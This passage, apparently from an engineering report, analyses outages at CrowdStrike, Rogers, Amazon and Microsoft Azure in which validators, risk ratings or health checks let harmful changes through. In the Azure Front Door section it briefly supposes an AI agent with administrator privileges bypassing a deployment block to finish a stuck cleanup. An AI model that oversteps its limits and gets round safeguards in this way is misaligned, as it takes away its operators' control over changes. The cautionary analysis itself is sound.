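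CrowdStrike traced the crashes to a mismatch between the file the validator used, which listed 21 pieces of information for the new patterns to examine, and the software on customers' machines, which supplied only 20.

### The sensor and its rules

CrowdStrike calls the Falcon program on each machine the sensor. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the machine's memory and hardware and which every other program depends on. From there the sensor can see programs start and files change, and stop a malicious program before it does harm. It also loads early when the machine starts, to catch malware that does the same.

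CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers may choose to stay one or two versions behind. Because attackers change their methods faster than that, CrowdStrike also sends out new detection rules several times a day. These rules are configuration that the existing code reads. CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and customers had no comparable way to hold them back, so a customer that had stayed on an older version could still receive a new rule within minutes of its release.

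CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the parts of this system. A Template Type is like a blank form for one kind of activity, and CrowdStrike builds it into the sensor's code. A Template Instance is like a completed form, in which an engineer has described the behaviour to look for. This section calls it a rule. A Channel File carries the rules to customers' machines after the Content Validator has checked the file at CrowdStrike. On each machine, a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter compares the rules with the activity there.

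The form in this incident covered named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another and which attackers also use. CrowdStrike delivered the form's rules in Channel File 291. It introduced the form in sensor version 7.11, which became generally available on 28 February 2024.

A separate definitions file records how many fields each form has and what kind of data belongs in each field. This file determined which fields appeared on the screen where CrowdStrike's engineers wrote rules, and the validator checked the finished rules against it. The interpreter, however, could use only the values that the sensor's code supplied.

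### Field 21

The definitions file defined 21 fields for the named-pipe form. When a program created a pipe, the sensor collected information about the event and passed it to the interpreter as a list of 20 values.

CrowdStrike's analysis does not list the fields, so suppose that field 1 holds the pipe's name and field 21 holds some detail about the program that created it. An engineer wants to detect every pipe whose name begins with "xq". She enters that pattern in field 1 and a wildcard, which accepts any value, in every other field. When a program creates a pipe, the interpreter compares the first value on the sensor's list with her pattern. It doesn't need to fetch a value for field 21, because any value would match, so it doesn't matter that the list ends at 20.

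The engineer then finds that harmless programs also create pipes with such names, so she narrows the rule by entering a real pattern in field 21, which is available on her screen. The validator passes the rule because the definitions file lists 21 fields and the pattern in the last one is acceptable. On a customer's machine, the interpreter then tries to read the 21st value from a list of 20.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules for named pipes, and one of them had a real pattern in field 21. No earlier rule had used that field.

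CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published five days after the outage, attributed it to "a bug in the Content Validator", and the full analysis in August called the bug a logic error. Those descriptions slightly overstate the validator's fault, because it correctly did the job CrowdStrike had defined for it, which was to check Channel Files against the definitions file. The company later fixed the mismatch by making the sensor supply 21 values, which suggests that the definitions file already had the intended number and that the sensor's code was wrong.

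A validator of this kind can work as designed and still approve a faulty change, because it checks the change against a description of the software that may be wrong. Requiring a wildcard in field 21 would have blocked the July rule, but CrowdStrike would have had no reason to add that check without knowing about the mismatch. To catch such mismatches in general, the validator needed data on how many values the sensors on customers' machines actually supplied.

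### How one missing value stopped the whole machine

CrowdStrike published part of the crash record from an affected machine, which shows what happened when the interpreter looked for the 21st value. Each entry in the sensor's list takes up 8 bytes and holds the memory address of a piece of text. To reach an entry, the interpreter multiplies its position, counting from zero, by 8 and moves that many bytes from the start of the list. The 21st entry has position 20, so the interpreter moved 160 bytes, exactly where a list of 20 entries ends.

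That memory held an unrelated number, which the interpreter treated as an address. Reading past the end of the intended data in this way is called an out-of-bounds read. Before using an address, the code checked that it was not zero, the conventional sign of a missing value. The stray number was not zero, so it passed. Comparing the requested position with the length of the list would have caught the problem, but CrowdStrike did not add that check until 25 July.

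The stray number was not a valid memory address, so the attempt to read from it failed. When an ordinary program makes this mistake, Windows closes only that program. Kernel code is not separated from the operating system in this way, so Windows stops the whole machine to avoid running with a kernel that may be corrupted. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from errors in its rules, but it could not recover from this one. The crash record includes a standard Windows warning that a program's usual means of catching errors does not work for this type of fault.

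Restarts often did not help because the faulty file was still on the disk and the sensor loaded early, so a machine could crash again as soon as a program created another pipe. According to GeekWire, CrowdStrike's remedy was to start each machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the file.

The withdrawal at 05:27 therefore protected machines that had not yet downloaded the update but did little for those that had, because a machine must be working to receive the last known good configuration. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in 2021, when the network they needed for the repair had failed, but CrowdStrike's customers had to deal with it separately on each affected computer.

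### Why the earlier tests found nothing

CrowdStrike had tested the named-pipe form both by hand and automatically before releasing it. The automated tests ran a fixed set of 12 cases, which engineers had chosen to represent normal use, on every supported version of Windows. They checked whether the right data reached the form and the right alerts came out. The handwritten rules for these tests all had a wildcard in field 21, so the automated tests did not cover any other matching rule for that field on any version of Windows.

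On 5 March 2024 CrowdStrike stress-tested the form on a variety of operating systems and workloads to see whether it would slow machines down, use too much memory or produce too many alerts. To give the sensor plenty of work, the test used a rule made of wildcards, which match any possible value. Such a rule could not reveal that the 21st value was missing.

The company released its first named-pipe rule later that day and three more between 8 and 24 April. All four worked as expected on customers' machines. Four successes would be weak statistical evidence even for rules of the same kind, and because these four had wildcards in field 21, they provided no evidence about a rule that used that field.

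Microsoft's testing programme for kernel drivers had also approved the sensor. SecurityWeek points out that Microsoft had evaluated and signed CrowdStrike's driver, and that the crash came from content passed to the driver from outside. CrowdStrike explains that the certification tests use the latest Channel Files available at the time. Version 7.11 came out a week before the first named-pipe rule, so its certification tests presumably included no live rule of that kind. Microsoft's approval could cover the code only with the configuration it had at that point, and CrowdStrike then changed the configuration several times a day.

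The company also fuzzed new versions, using a tool to feed them large amounts of random or malformed input to provoke errors. Fuzzing is a sensible way to find out-of-bounds reads. But CrowdStrike did not report finishing fuzz tests of the Channel 291 form until its August analysis, and it said it was extending them to other kinds of rule.

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the July rules to customers: the laboratory test in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of the earlier rules over four months of use by customers. An engineer might reasonably have thought on 19 July that this evidence was strong.

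None of the three safeguards checked the assumption that the sensor supplied every value the form required, so this was a common-cause failure. The test and the earlier rules never used field 21, and the validator assumed a 21st value existed because the definitions file listed one. More tests of the same kind would have increased CrowdStrike's confidence without making the July rule any safer. Running that rule once in a real interpreter would very likely have crashed the test machine.

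### Costs of the outage

The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run services that other people depend on. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut people off from banking and healthcare services.

Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage* gives figures from machines that share their crash reports with Microsoft. CrowdStrike's driver caused no crashes on these machines the day before the outage, but on 19 July it caused more than 4 million crashes on more than 2 million of them. That is about two crashes per machine, which is consistent with computers restarting and crashing again.

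Recovery took days because technicians had to repair so many machines individually. On 29 July, ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it was almost back to normal.

Gizmodo cites an estimate that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines was the hardest-hit airline. Stempel (2025) reports in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* that Delta cancelled 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers, and put its lost revenue and extra expenses at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million in fuel savings.

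CrowdStrike's own direct expenses have been much smaller. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, lists expenses after insurance of $60.1 million for the financial year that ended in January 2025 and $117.7 million for the next. Another $18.1 million in the quarter to 30 April 2026 brings the total to about $196 million. These figures exclude lost sales and damage to the company's reputation. Even so, CrowdStrike's customers and their own customers seem to have borne most of the cost of a testing decision they had no part in.

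### Six findings and what CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's August analysis contains six findings, each with one or more fixes. Some fixes make the validator or the tests more accurate, and others reduce the harm when a faulty rule gets past them.

| What CrowdStrike found | What it changed | Helps if the validator is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the form's number of fields with the sensor's number of inputs when engineers built the sensor | The build tool makes this comparison, from 27 July | No, but removes one cause of wrong verdicts |
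| The interpreter did not check whether a value was within the list | Bounds check added on 25 July; the sensor now supplies 21 inputs; fixes for older versions due by 9 August | Yes, prevents the crash |
| Tests covered too few kinds of pattern | Tests use a real pattern in every field of every form | Only for faults in the form itself |
| The validator assumed 21 inputs | Only wildcards allowed in field 21; a broader check on the number of inputs due by 19 August | No, repairs the validator |
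| Testing did not run each new rule in the interpreter | Every new rule goes through tests before release | Yes, as a second check |
| Rules had no staged rollout | Canary, successively larger groups and more control for customers | Yes, limits the blast radius |

CrowdStrike's quickest repair to the validator was to allow only wildcards in field 21. This prevented another rule like the one of 19 July and protected customers whose sensors still supplied 20 values, but it left the field temporarily useless.

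The broader check is harder to do. It has to reject any rule that uses more fields than the interpreter will receive, and that number may differ between machines because customers run several versions of the sensor at once. If the validator reads the number from another file that people maintain by hand, that file can be wrong too. The new comparison in the build tool is more dependable because it examines the form and the sensor's code together. CrowdStrike also used it to confirm that no other form, on any operating system, had the wrong number of inputs.

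Testing each new rule in the interpreter avoids having to decide which file is correct, because the test uses the software that will read the rule. Microsoft later adopted a similar idea for Azure Front Door, using an isolated test process. The method works only to the extent that the test machine resembles customers' machines, because a rule might be harmless on the newest sensor but crash one two versions older.

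The bounds check runs inside the sensor and is the last safeguard. It compares the requested position with the length of the list and blocks any read past the end, whether the cause is a mistaken definitions file, a careless engineer or a damaged download. A rule that refers to a missing value probably still can't detect the attack it describes, but missing one kind of attack is a much smaller loss for the customer than a computer that won't start.

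Under the new rollout, CrowdStrike gathers data from each group of machines for a time before moving on to the next, looking for crashes, slow machines and sudden surges of false alarms. A crashed machine cannot report its own crash, so the rollout has to treat a sensor that stops reporting as a sign of harm. Similarly, a gate should stop a change when no canary result arrives.

Customers can now choose when and where they receive new rules. A hospital might install them immediately on its office computers but delay them on machines in the operating theatres, which would lack the newest protection during the delay. If most customers chose to wait, the early groups would be small and might contain few of the unusual machines on which faults appear.

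A more radical way to limit harm would be to move security software out of the kernel, so that a fault like this one would crash only that program and not Windows. CrowdStrike has said that it will use alternatives to the kernel as Microsoft provides them, but it disputes that the move alone would make its product reliable. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that only a kernel driver can keep up with some of the busiest file and network operations, and that a program outside the kernel could hardly detect certain ways in which ransomware encrypts files. This is a reasonable case for observing and blocking activity from the kernel, but a less persuasive one for interpreting every rule there, particularly a rule that CrowdStrike said it had released to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

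### A "confluence" of issues, or a missing rollout

In its summary, CrowdStrike attributes the crash to "the confluence of these issues": the mismatch in the number of inputs, the interpreter's out-of-bounds read and the lack of a test with a real pattern in field 21. This is a convincing explanation of why a machine crashed, because correcting any one of the three would have prevented the failure.

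CrowdStrike lists the lack of a staged rollout later than the three, as its sixth finding. There it advises that each rule "should be deployed in a staged rollout" but does not say why rules had been exempt. The company's critics give the lack of a staged rollout much more weight, because they are asking why one bad rule crashed millions of machines.

David Weston, who heads Windows security at Microsoft, said that any memory fault like this one can cause widespread outages "when not combined with safe deployment practices". Microsoft had an interest in directing attention to CrowdStrike's procedures, since Windows was the system that stopped working. Delta, whose interest is even plainer, alleges in its lawsuit that CrowdStrike would have detected the error by testing the update on one computer.

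The technical record supports Delta on this point. The crash required only a Windows machine with a recent sensor and a program that created a named pipe, a routine event. It did not depend on heavy traffic, the time of day or the loss of spare capacity. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused crashes on the first machines it reached, which is the kind of fault a canary catches best. Google's faulty configuration in 2016 did no obvious harm until it had reached nearly every site.

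Having a first group at all would have mattered more than its size. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed and had stopped there, the update would have disabled about 85,000 computers, which would still have been a serious incident. If it had begun with its own staff's machines, as it already did for new versions of the sensor, customers might never have heard of the fault.

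Testing the July update on a handful of machines would have revealed the crashes within minutes, and customers would have lost little protection during so short a delay. CrowdStrike's best defence is that a customer who waits for a rule may suffer a break-in that the rule would have stopped. The company first said that the update targeted pipes used in current attacks, which would make a delay of several days hard to justify. In its preliminary review, however, it also described the update's purpose as gathering data, which is less urgent than blocking an attack.

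The critics better explain the scale of the outage. A staged rollout, like a bounds check or a trial of the new rule in a real interpreter, would have worked even if nobody at CrowdStrike had thought of field 21 beforehand. CrowdStrike already released code in stages, so its failure to do the same for rules is harder to excuse. It seems to have considered rules safer because they were only data, although the kernel code that read them could crash the machine. Cloudflare made much the same distinction between software and configuration until its outages in late 2025.

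The other findings still matter. Staged deployment would have left the faulty interpreter on millions of machines, where it could fail again, and it would do little to protect against a rule that silently stopped the sensor from detecting one type of attack.

### The Delta lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, and CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day. According to Security Management, CrowdStrike argues that Delta's negligence caused the excessive cancellations and that the airline's "antiquated IT infrastructure" slowed its recovery. Other airlines recovered faster, which gives the argument some support but does not show how much of the delay was Delta's fault.

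On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. She also allowed a narrower claim that CrowdStrike had fraudulently promised not to introduce an unauthorized back door into Delta's computers. She referred to the allegation about testing on one computer and to a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". She ruled only that Delta could try to prove its case, not that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent.

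Stempel's Reuters report on the ruling emphasised that much of the lawsuit could continue, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* focused on the claims the judge dismissed, which were intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. The larger dispute is over how much CrowdStrike might owe. Its lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", around a hundredth of what Delta says it lost.

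According to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, the case was still in discovery, the pre-trial stage in which the two sides obtain evidence from each other. That evidence could show who decided to exempt rules from staged rollout, and whether anyone at the company had objected.

CrowdStrike has done well in the other main cases. In June 2025, a federal court dismissed a suit by airline passengers, ruling that federal airline law overrides such claims under state law (CrowdStrike, 2025). An appeals court upheld that decision on 20 May 2026. Shareholders who accused the company of misleading statements lost in January 2026 and did not appeal. Passengers have also sued Delta, accusing it of unlawfully refusing full refunds. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge has allowed them to revive some of the claims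 the court had dismissed.

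## Rogers in 2022, Amazon and Microsoft in 2025: further checks that let changes through

The outages at Google, Facebook and CrowdStrike occurred over eight years and had different technical causes. Rogers, Amazon and Microsoft have also had large outages in which a check existed but the harmful change went ahead. These outages involved several ways of failing that the earlier ones did not. We can't tell from these cases how often checks fail, because operators seldom publish reports about checks that worked.

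### Rogers: a risk rating that fell with success

Rogers Communications sells mobile, internet and telephone service across Canada, and in 2022 traffic for all three passed through one set of central routers, known as the core. The core failed early on 8 July, during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. More than 12 million customers lost service for up to 26 hours, and many could not call 911.

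Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, obtained an independent review of the outage, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The review explains that Rogers used an algorithm to rate the risk of planned changes, and that the rating determined how much checking a change received. The algorithm rated the start of the upgrade "High" and later changes "Medium". It rated the sixth phase "Low" because its formula lowered the rating when earlier phases succeeded. With a Low rating, staff did not have to examine the change more closely, get higher-level approval or test it in a laboratory.

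In the sixth phase, Rogers deleted a filter from its distribution routers to tidy up the configuration. These routers connect customers' part of the network to the core. They receive routes to the whole internet through BGP and pass some of them to the core through OSPF, a protocol for routing within a single company's network. The filter limited what they passed on. Staff began removing it at 04:43, starting with one router. The distribution routers then sent the core far more routes than it could hold, and the core routers began to fail within two minutes.

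The seven phases were different pieces of work, not the same edit repeated on seven groups of routers, so five successes were weak evidence about the sixth. The earlier phases showed that the staff and their tools were in good order, which might justify a lower estimate of the chance of a slip, but they showed almost nothing about what removing this filter would do. CrowdStrike was similarly reassured in 2024 by four earlier rules that had never used the faulty field.

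The rating also weakened several safeguards at once, because closer scrutiny, senior approval and laboratory testing all depended on it. Any of the three might have caught the mistake. Rogers' audit of configuration changes did not flag the deletion either. Xona Partners call the Low rating contrary to industry practice, under which any change to how BGP routes enter a core network counts as high risk, whatever came before it.

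A laboratory test would have been less certain to reveal the problem. The core routers crashed because of the number of routes, so a test network with a few hundred routes might have run well without the filter. A limit on the number of routes that a core router accepts would have been more dependable, since it works even if the rating is wrong and nobody runs a test. Rogers had not set such a limit but has since done so.

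Like Facebook's engineers the year before, Rogers' staff lost the network they needed for the repair. The router management system and most of the staff's phones ran over the core, so the company had to send SIM cards from rival operators to its remote sites. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and its technicians first concentrated on the core routers, where the symptoms were. They took about 14 hours to trace the fault to the distribution routers.

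Rogers has replaced the algorithm, and Xona Partners report that the new one would have rated the sixth phase High. That is weak evidence, because Rogers designed it after the outage with this change in mind, and the reviewers caution that only use will show how good it is. Laboratory testing can now lower a change's rating, which does look like an improvement, because a test of the change itself is much better evidence than the success of a different change. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) concludes that Rogers' measures addressed the cause of the outage, and says the company confirmed it had carried out all of them.

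### Amazon: a check that was out of date

Rogers' algorithm used evidence about the wrong changes. At Amazon, software checked the right change correctly, but the result was out of date by the time the software acted on it.

DynamoDB is a database service that Amazon rents to customers and uses for many of its own products. Programs find it through DNS, under a separate name for each region. The machines behind each name change constantly as Amazon adds capacity or removes broken equipment, so software keeps the DNS records up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software's two parts. The Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic and the share for each. The Enactor puts the plan into effect, and three copies of it run independently in separate locations so that the work continues if one fails.

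Before an Enactor applied a plan, it checked that the plan was newer than the one already in use. It made this check once, at the start, and then worked through a list of endpoints, the DNS names at which programs reach DynamoDB. Normally it finished quickly. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, one Enactor was unusually slow. With invented plan numbers, the events ran like this:

1. Enactor A checks plan 100 against the current plan, 99. Plan 100 is newer, so A starts to apply it, but it has to retry several endpoints and falls far behind.
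2. The Planner keeps working and produces many more plans, up to plan 140.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 140, finds that it is newer than the current plan and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. Enactor A finally reaches the main endpoint for the region and writes plan 100 over plan 140. It does not repeat its check.
5. Enactor B, having finished, starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 140. It deletes plan 100, which the main endpoint is now using.

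The deletion removed every address from the main endpoint's DNS record. From 23:48, programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. The software could not repair the record because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers identified the DNS problem at 00:38 and restored all the records by 02:25.

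Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The usual fix is to make the check part of the update rather than checking once beforehand. The Enactor would instruct the DNS service to replace the current plan only if that plan's number is below 100, and the service would reject the update. Amazon already applied each update as a single transaction, so two Enactors could not leave an endpoint with a mixture of two plans, but the transaction evidently did not compare the plans' ages.

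The clean-up made its own assumption, that a very old plan was no longer in use. If it had checked, DynamoDB would have kept running on plan 100. Some of the machines on that plan's list might have been overloaded or gone, but that would have been far better than having an empty list.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans. Running three Enactors protected the system if one failed, but it also made the race possible. AI agents are likely to have the same problem when several of them work on one system. If one agent gets approval for a long series of commands, another may change the system before the first has finished, so the remaining commands run on a system that differs from the one they were approved for.

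### Health checks that removed working machines

Amazon's outage continued after the company restored DynamoDB's addresses. A backlog of work kept new virtual machines from starting normally for most of the day, and those that started often had to wait for their network settings. Amazon's load balancers, which spread requests across many machines, began using some of these new machines before the settings had arrived.

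The load balancers' health checks therefore failed, although the machines were sound. The same machines then passed later checks and failed again, so the system kept removing them from service and putting them back. This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic response that took whole locations out of service for some load balancers. At 09:36 engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

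A similar loop caused an outage of nearly six hours on 29 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. It affected the Microsoft service through which customers in one Swedish region use OpenAI's models. Each copy of a supporting program had to connect to a database to pass its health check. After a routine deployment cleared some stored data at the busiest time of day, requests to the program rose to about 20 times their normal level and used up all the available network connections. The database was still working, but the copies could no longer reach it, so they failed the check and restarted automatically, which left fewer copies to handle the requests. Service recovered within 18 minutes once engineers removed the database from the health check.

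These are false blocks, and they did so much damage because software acted on every one of them. Amazon's remedy is to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This caps the harm from a wrong result, though it does not make the check more accurate.

Amazon's customer support site failed in a related way. Amazon had designed it to skip a system that supplies account details if that system did not respond. During the outage the system responded incorrectly, so the site did not skip it and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

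### How Azure Front Door releases a customer's change

Microsoft's two outages in October 2025 are the most instructive of these cases, because the company had most of the safeguards that CrowdStrike lacked. Azure Front Door receives web traffic for hundreds of thousands of customers at more than 210 sites. It sends each customer's configuration to servers worldwide, and every server handles thousands of customers, so one customer's settings can crash a server that many others depend on.

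Tiwari and colleagues describe how a change moves through Azure Front Door. A shop that wants to send visitors to a new server, for example, enters a new routing rule, and the control plane translates the rule into metadata that the servers at the sites can read. A protection system named ConfigShield then releases the metadata in stages, first to test and canary sites and then in growing waves. At each stage the servers must stay within strict limits on errors and response times. ConfigShield also rechecks the earlier stages for problems that have appeared since.

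On each server, a master process loads the new configuration and passes it to the worker processes, which handle customer traffic. Requests already in progress continue with the old version. Once the workers have switched to the new version, the server reports success to the deployment system. The master process later frees the memory the old version occupied. In October 2025, a crash of the master process stopped the whole server.

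### 9 October: engineers went around the block

On 7 October a customer's change triggered a bug in the control plane, which produced metadata that the servers could not handle. ConfigShield correctly stopped the metadata from spreading, but it was stuck in the system, and engineers set out to remove it by hand. Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* puts the start of this cleanup at 07:30 UTC on 9 October.

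The cleanup bypassed ConfigShield and let the metadata move beyond the canary sites to the next stage, where master processes crashed as they loaded it. Customers began to have trouble at 07:50, and the disruption peaked at 09:15. It was worst in Africa, where it affected about 16% of availability, and in Europe, where it affected about 6%. Front Door was fully available again by 12:50, although some customers still had slow connections.

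Microsoft's check had worked two days earlier, and the engineers had its correct result, whereas Google's software lost a correct result in 2016. The timeline attributes the crashes to a "previously identified" bug, which suggests that someone at Microsoft already knew why the metadata was dangerous. The engineers probably thought of the work as tidying up rather than a deployment. Rogers' staff were also tidying a configuration when they deleted their filter.

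Microsoft has since changed its tools and procedures so that cleanup and maintenance go through the same stages and health checks as any other configuration change. Engineers can no longer bypass those checks as they did before, but they must now rely on ConfigShield even when ConfigShield itself is broken. Google keeps separate emergency tools for that situation. A company that allows such tools has to decide who may use them. An AI agent with administrator privileges and an instruction to clear a stuck update could easily choose the manual route, because the block is preventing it from finishing its task.

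### 29 October: the crash came after the checks

Nobody bypassed ConfigShield in the second outage. A different sequence of customer changes, processed by two versions of the control plane, again produced metadata that the servers could not handle safely. This time the master processes loaded it without trouble. The workers switched to it, the servers reported success, and errors and response times stayed within their limits. Each stage passed, and the metadata reached every site.

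Then the master processes began to free the memory that held the old configuration. Software commonly does this by counting how many parts of a program still use a piece of data and freeing the data when the count reaches zero. The new metadata triggered a hidden bug in Azure Front Door's counting code, and master processes crashed around the world. The cleanup was asynchronous (it ran later, in the background), and the rollout did not wait for it.

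The outage disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) put its length at nearly nine hours. ThousandEyes, which monitors the internet from outside, saw servers refuse connections immediately, whereas overloaded servers usually slow down first. Overload did make the outage worse, though. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by The Stack that as failed servers dropped out, traffic became uneven across the rest, causing intermittent failures even in regions where many servers still worked.

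ConfigShield's measurements were accurate at the time, but it took them too early. The failure became worldwide because the rollout was fast. ConfigShield rechecks earlier stages before it moves on, so a crash at the canary sites would have stopped the rollout if it had come soon enough. *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, an unofficial and not very reliable analysis, puts the background cleanup at six minutes or more after deployment. Suppose each server crashes six minutes after it loads the bad configuration. If the rollout takes five minutes, every site has the configuration before any server fails. If it takes 45 minutes, the canary servers crash while most of the world still has the old version, and the same health checks halt the rollout.

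A longer wait catches only faults that appear during it, and nobody knows in advance how late a crash will come. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that hidden bugs in Front Door's own software can go undetected even through its much slower rollout and appear only under a particular combination of traffic and configuration.

### A bad configuration saved as the last known good

On 29 October the bad metadata finished rolling out before the servers crashed, so the system saved it as the last known good configuration. An automatic rollback to that copy would have restored the bad metadata.

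The rollback therefore depended on the same health check as the rollout. When a company's rollback relies on its health check, a fault that the check misses gets past both, so the two amount to a single safeguard. According to InfoQ's timeline, Microsoft blocked all further configuration changes at 17:30 UTC and began deploying a "last known good" configuration ten minutes later. This must have been an older or corrected copy, since the newest saved copy contained the fault.

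Microsoft can now return to any earlier saved version with one click, which helps if somebody knows which version predates the fault. The company has also set up a separate fleet of servers for its own critical services and runs that fleet on a day-old configuration. Any fault in a new configuration then has a day to appear elsewhere before the configuration reaches that fleet. However, when traffic moves to the fleet, changes from the past day are missing, such as a rule to block a new attack.

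Recovery was slow even with a sound configuration. A crashed master process takes about an hour to restart if it can reuse the files stored on its own server. In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues explained that on 29 October a second bug had marked these files as unusable. Each server then had to fetch and translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again, although almost all of those settings had been fine. This took about four and a half hours. The software now discards only the settings of a customer whose own files fail a check. Microsoft also planned to load busy customers' settings first and the others' when someone visits their sites, which should cut a complete recovery to under ten minutes.

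### Two accounts of why the checks failed

In its first public account of 29 October, quoted by InfoQ, Microsoft said the protection mechanisms failed because of "a software defect that allowed deployments to bypass safety validations". In December, Tiwari and colleagues wrote instead that the health checks had all passed and that the crash came afterwards.

If the deployment bypassed the checks, the remedy is to make sure that they always run. That would achieve nothing if the checks ran and passed, in which case the harm has to be made to appear before they return a result. A bypass fits the outage of 9 October much better than that of 29 October.

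The two accounts may describe the same thing. The risky step ran in the background, so a deployment could go ahead before the step had finished, and an engineer writing in a hurry might call that a bypass. Either way, the December account is more convincing, because it identifies the step at which each crash occurred and because Microsoft's repairs for 29 October deal with timing. CrowdStrike's explanation also became more exact between its first review and its full analysis, so any operator's early statement about a failed check is best treated as provisional.

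### The repairs and the Food Taster

Microsoft fixed the bugs in both the control plane and the servers, but those fixes protect only against a repeat of the same fault. For more general protection, it made the servers process configuration synchronously. A server now finishes all the work on a new configuration, including the part that used to run in the background, before it reports success. Microsoft expects any crash caused by incompatible metadata to show up within ten seconds at each stage. It also added rollout stages and lengthened the waits between them, which gives some protection against faults that still appear late.

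A second group of repairs is for when a bad configuration gets through anyway. If the master process crashes, the workers now keep serving customers with the configuration they already have, though they accept no new settings.

Microsoft then added a process called the Food Taster, after the servants who tested a ruler's meals for poison. It runs on every server, separately from the processes that handle traffic, and is the first to read and check each new configuration. The master process loads the configuration and passes it to the workers only if the Food Taster finishes and returns "Config OK". A configuration that crashes the Food Taster therefore doesn't affect customers.

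Unlike CrowdStrike's validator, the Food Taster does not rely on a separate description of the software that will read the configuration. It also checks the configuration on each server, whereas a canary checks it at one site that has to represent all the others.

However, the Food Taster handles no customer traffic, so it cannot reveal a fault that appears only under traffic. The bug of 29 October was in the code that frees old configurations, and on a working server that code must wait for requests still using them. If a counting error arises only when such requests exist, the Food Taster could approve the configuration and the workers could still fail. The canary sites and longer waits are meant to catch such faults.

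Microsoft tests the arrangement in drills. In one drill in January 2026, engineers sent a faulty customer configuration to the servers. Tiwari and colleagues report that the Food Taster crashed as intended, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and customer traffic was unaffected. This is good evidence that the alarm works and that its signal reaches the deployment system, the step that failed at Google. It is weaker evidence about unknown faults, because the engineers chose a fault they expected the Food Taster to catch. Microsoft also planned to fuzz the metadata that the control plane produces and to test sequences of changes that span several control-plane versions, like the sequence that caused the outage on 29 October.

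### What the extra checking costs

After the outage, Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes from 29 October to 5 November while it put the first safeguards in place. When it allowed changes again, each took about 45 minutes to reach every site.

Urgent corrections and security rules had to wait as well. Microsoft always regarded the 45-minute wait as temporary, because a check on each server would reduce the need to wait to see whether problems appeared at other sites. With the Food Taster in place, the company had cut the wait to about 20 minutes by March 2026 and aimed for about 15 by the end of April.

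Microsoft seems to have missed that target, at least at first. A May 2026 version of its *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* still allowed up to 20 minutes for a single change, "for added safety". Changes also queue, so if a customer submits a correction while a faulty change is still spreading, the correction starts only after the faulty change has reached the whole world. The two together take about 40 minutes.

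By March 2026 Microsoft had finished repairing how it releases and loads Front Door's configuration. The remaining large project, scheduled for June 2026, was to divide Front Door into many small cells so that one customer's settings could harm only a few others. Microsoft has since published a third article on the repairs, which it had said would cover this isolation. It advises customers with critical services to assume that Front Door can become unavailable and to prepare another route for their traffic.

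### September 2026: another check that ran too early

A year after the Front Door outages, a different Microsoft service failed because a health check passed too soon. ExpressRoute gateways connect companies' own networks to Azure, and they run in redundant pairs so that one can carry the traffic while Microsoft updates the other. On 30 September 2026, a large number of updates resumed in many regions at about the same time after a temporary restriction ended, although Microsoft had meant them to go out gradually. The restarting gateways all requested their configuration from the same regional systems, which an earlier change had slowed, and these systems could not keep up.

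The health check marked a restarted gateway as healthy before it had recovered its configuration and routes, so the update moved on to the second gateway of the pair while the first still could not carry traffic. Some customers then had no working gateway and lost their connection to Azure. The redundancy should have made the update safe, but it depended on the check to keep one gateway running.

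The last known good configuration worked this time. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the affected gateways loaded it from their own disks and reconnected. The stored copies were sound because the fault was in delivering the configuration, not in its contents. Microsoft plans to make the health check wait until a gateway has fully recovered its configuration and routes, and expects to finish this change in March 2027.

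## What an approval is worth: error rates, shared assumptions and repeated attempts

The large outages between 2016 and 2025 show seven ways a check can let a harmful change through. The table covers whether a stricter rule, an independent check or a smaller blast radius would have helped in each case.

| Where the check broke | Incident | Stricter rule? | Independent check? | Smaller blast radius? |
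|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Only a rule based on the inputs the sensor really supplied | Yes: a trial in the real interpreter | Yes: the first machines crashed at once |
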